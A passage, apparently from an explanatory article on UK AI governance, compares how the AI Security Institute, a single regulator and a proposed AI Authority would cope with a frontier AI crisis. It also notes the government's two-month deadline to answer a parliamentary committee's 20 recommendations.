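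The three designs would work differently in a crisis. Today, a surge in discrimination complaints wouldn't take staff from the AI Security Institute, but nobody could compel a laboratory to follow the advice of the institute's experts. A single regulator could, if the experts worked for it or had agreed to help. But it would also receive the complaints, and a backlog could slowly draw those experts away from frontier AI. An AI Authority like the one Holmes wants would leave complaints with the existing regulators, so it could give a frontier emergency its full attention, but it could only offer advice unless Parliament also gave someone the power to stop a dangerous model.

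The UK government had two months to reply to the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*). Any reply would first have to deal with the AI Security Institute, which has the specialists but depends on voluntary access to models. A new regulator with the power to fine companies would therefore need a legal right to test models from its first day.
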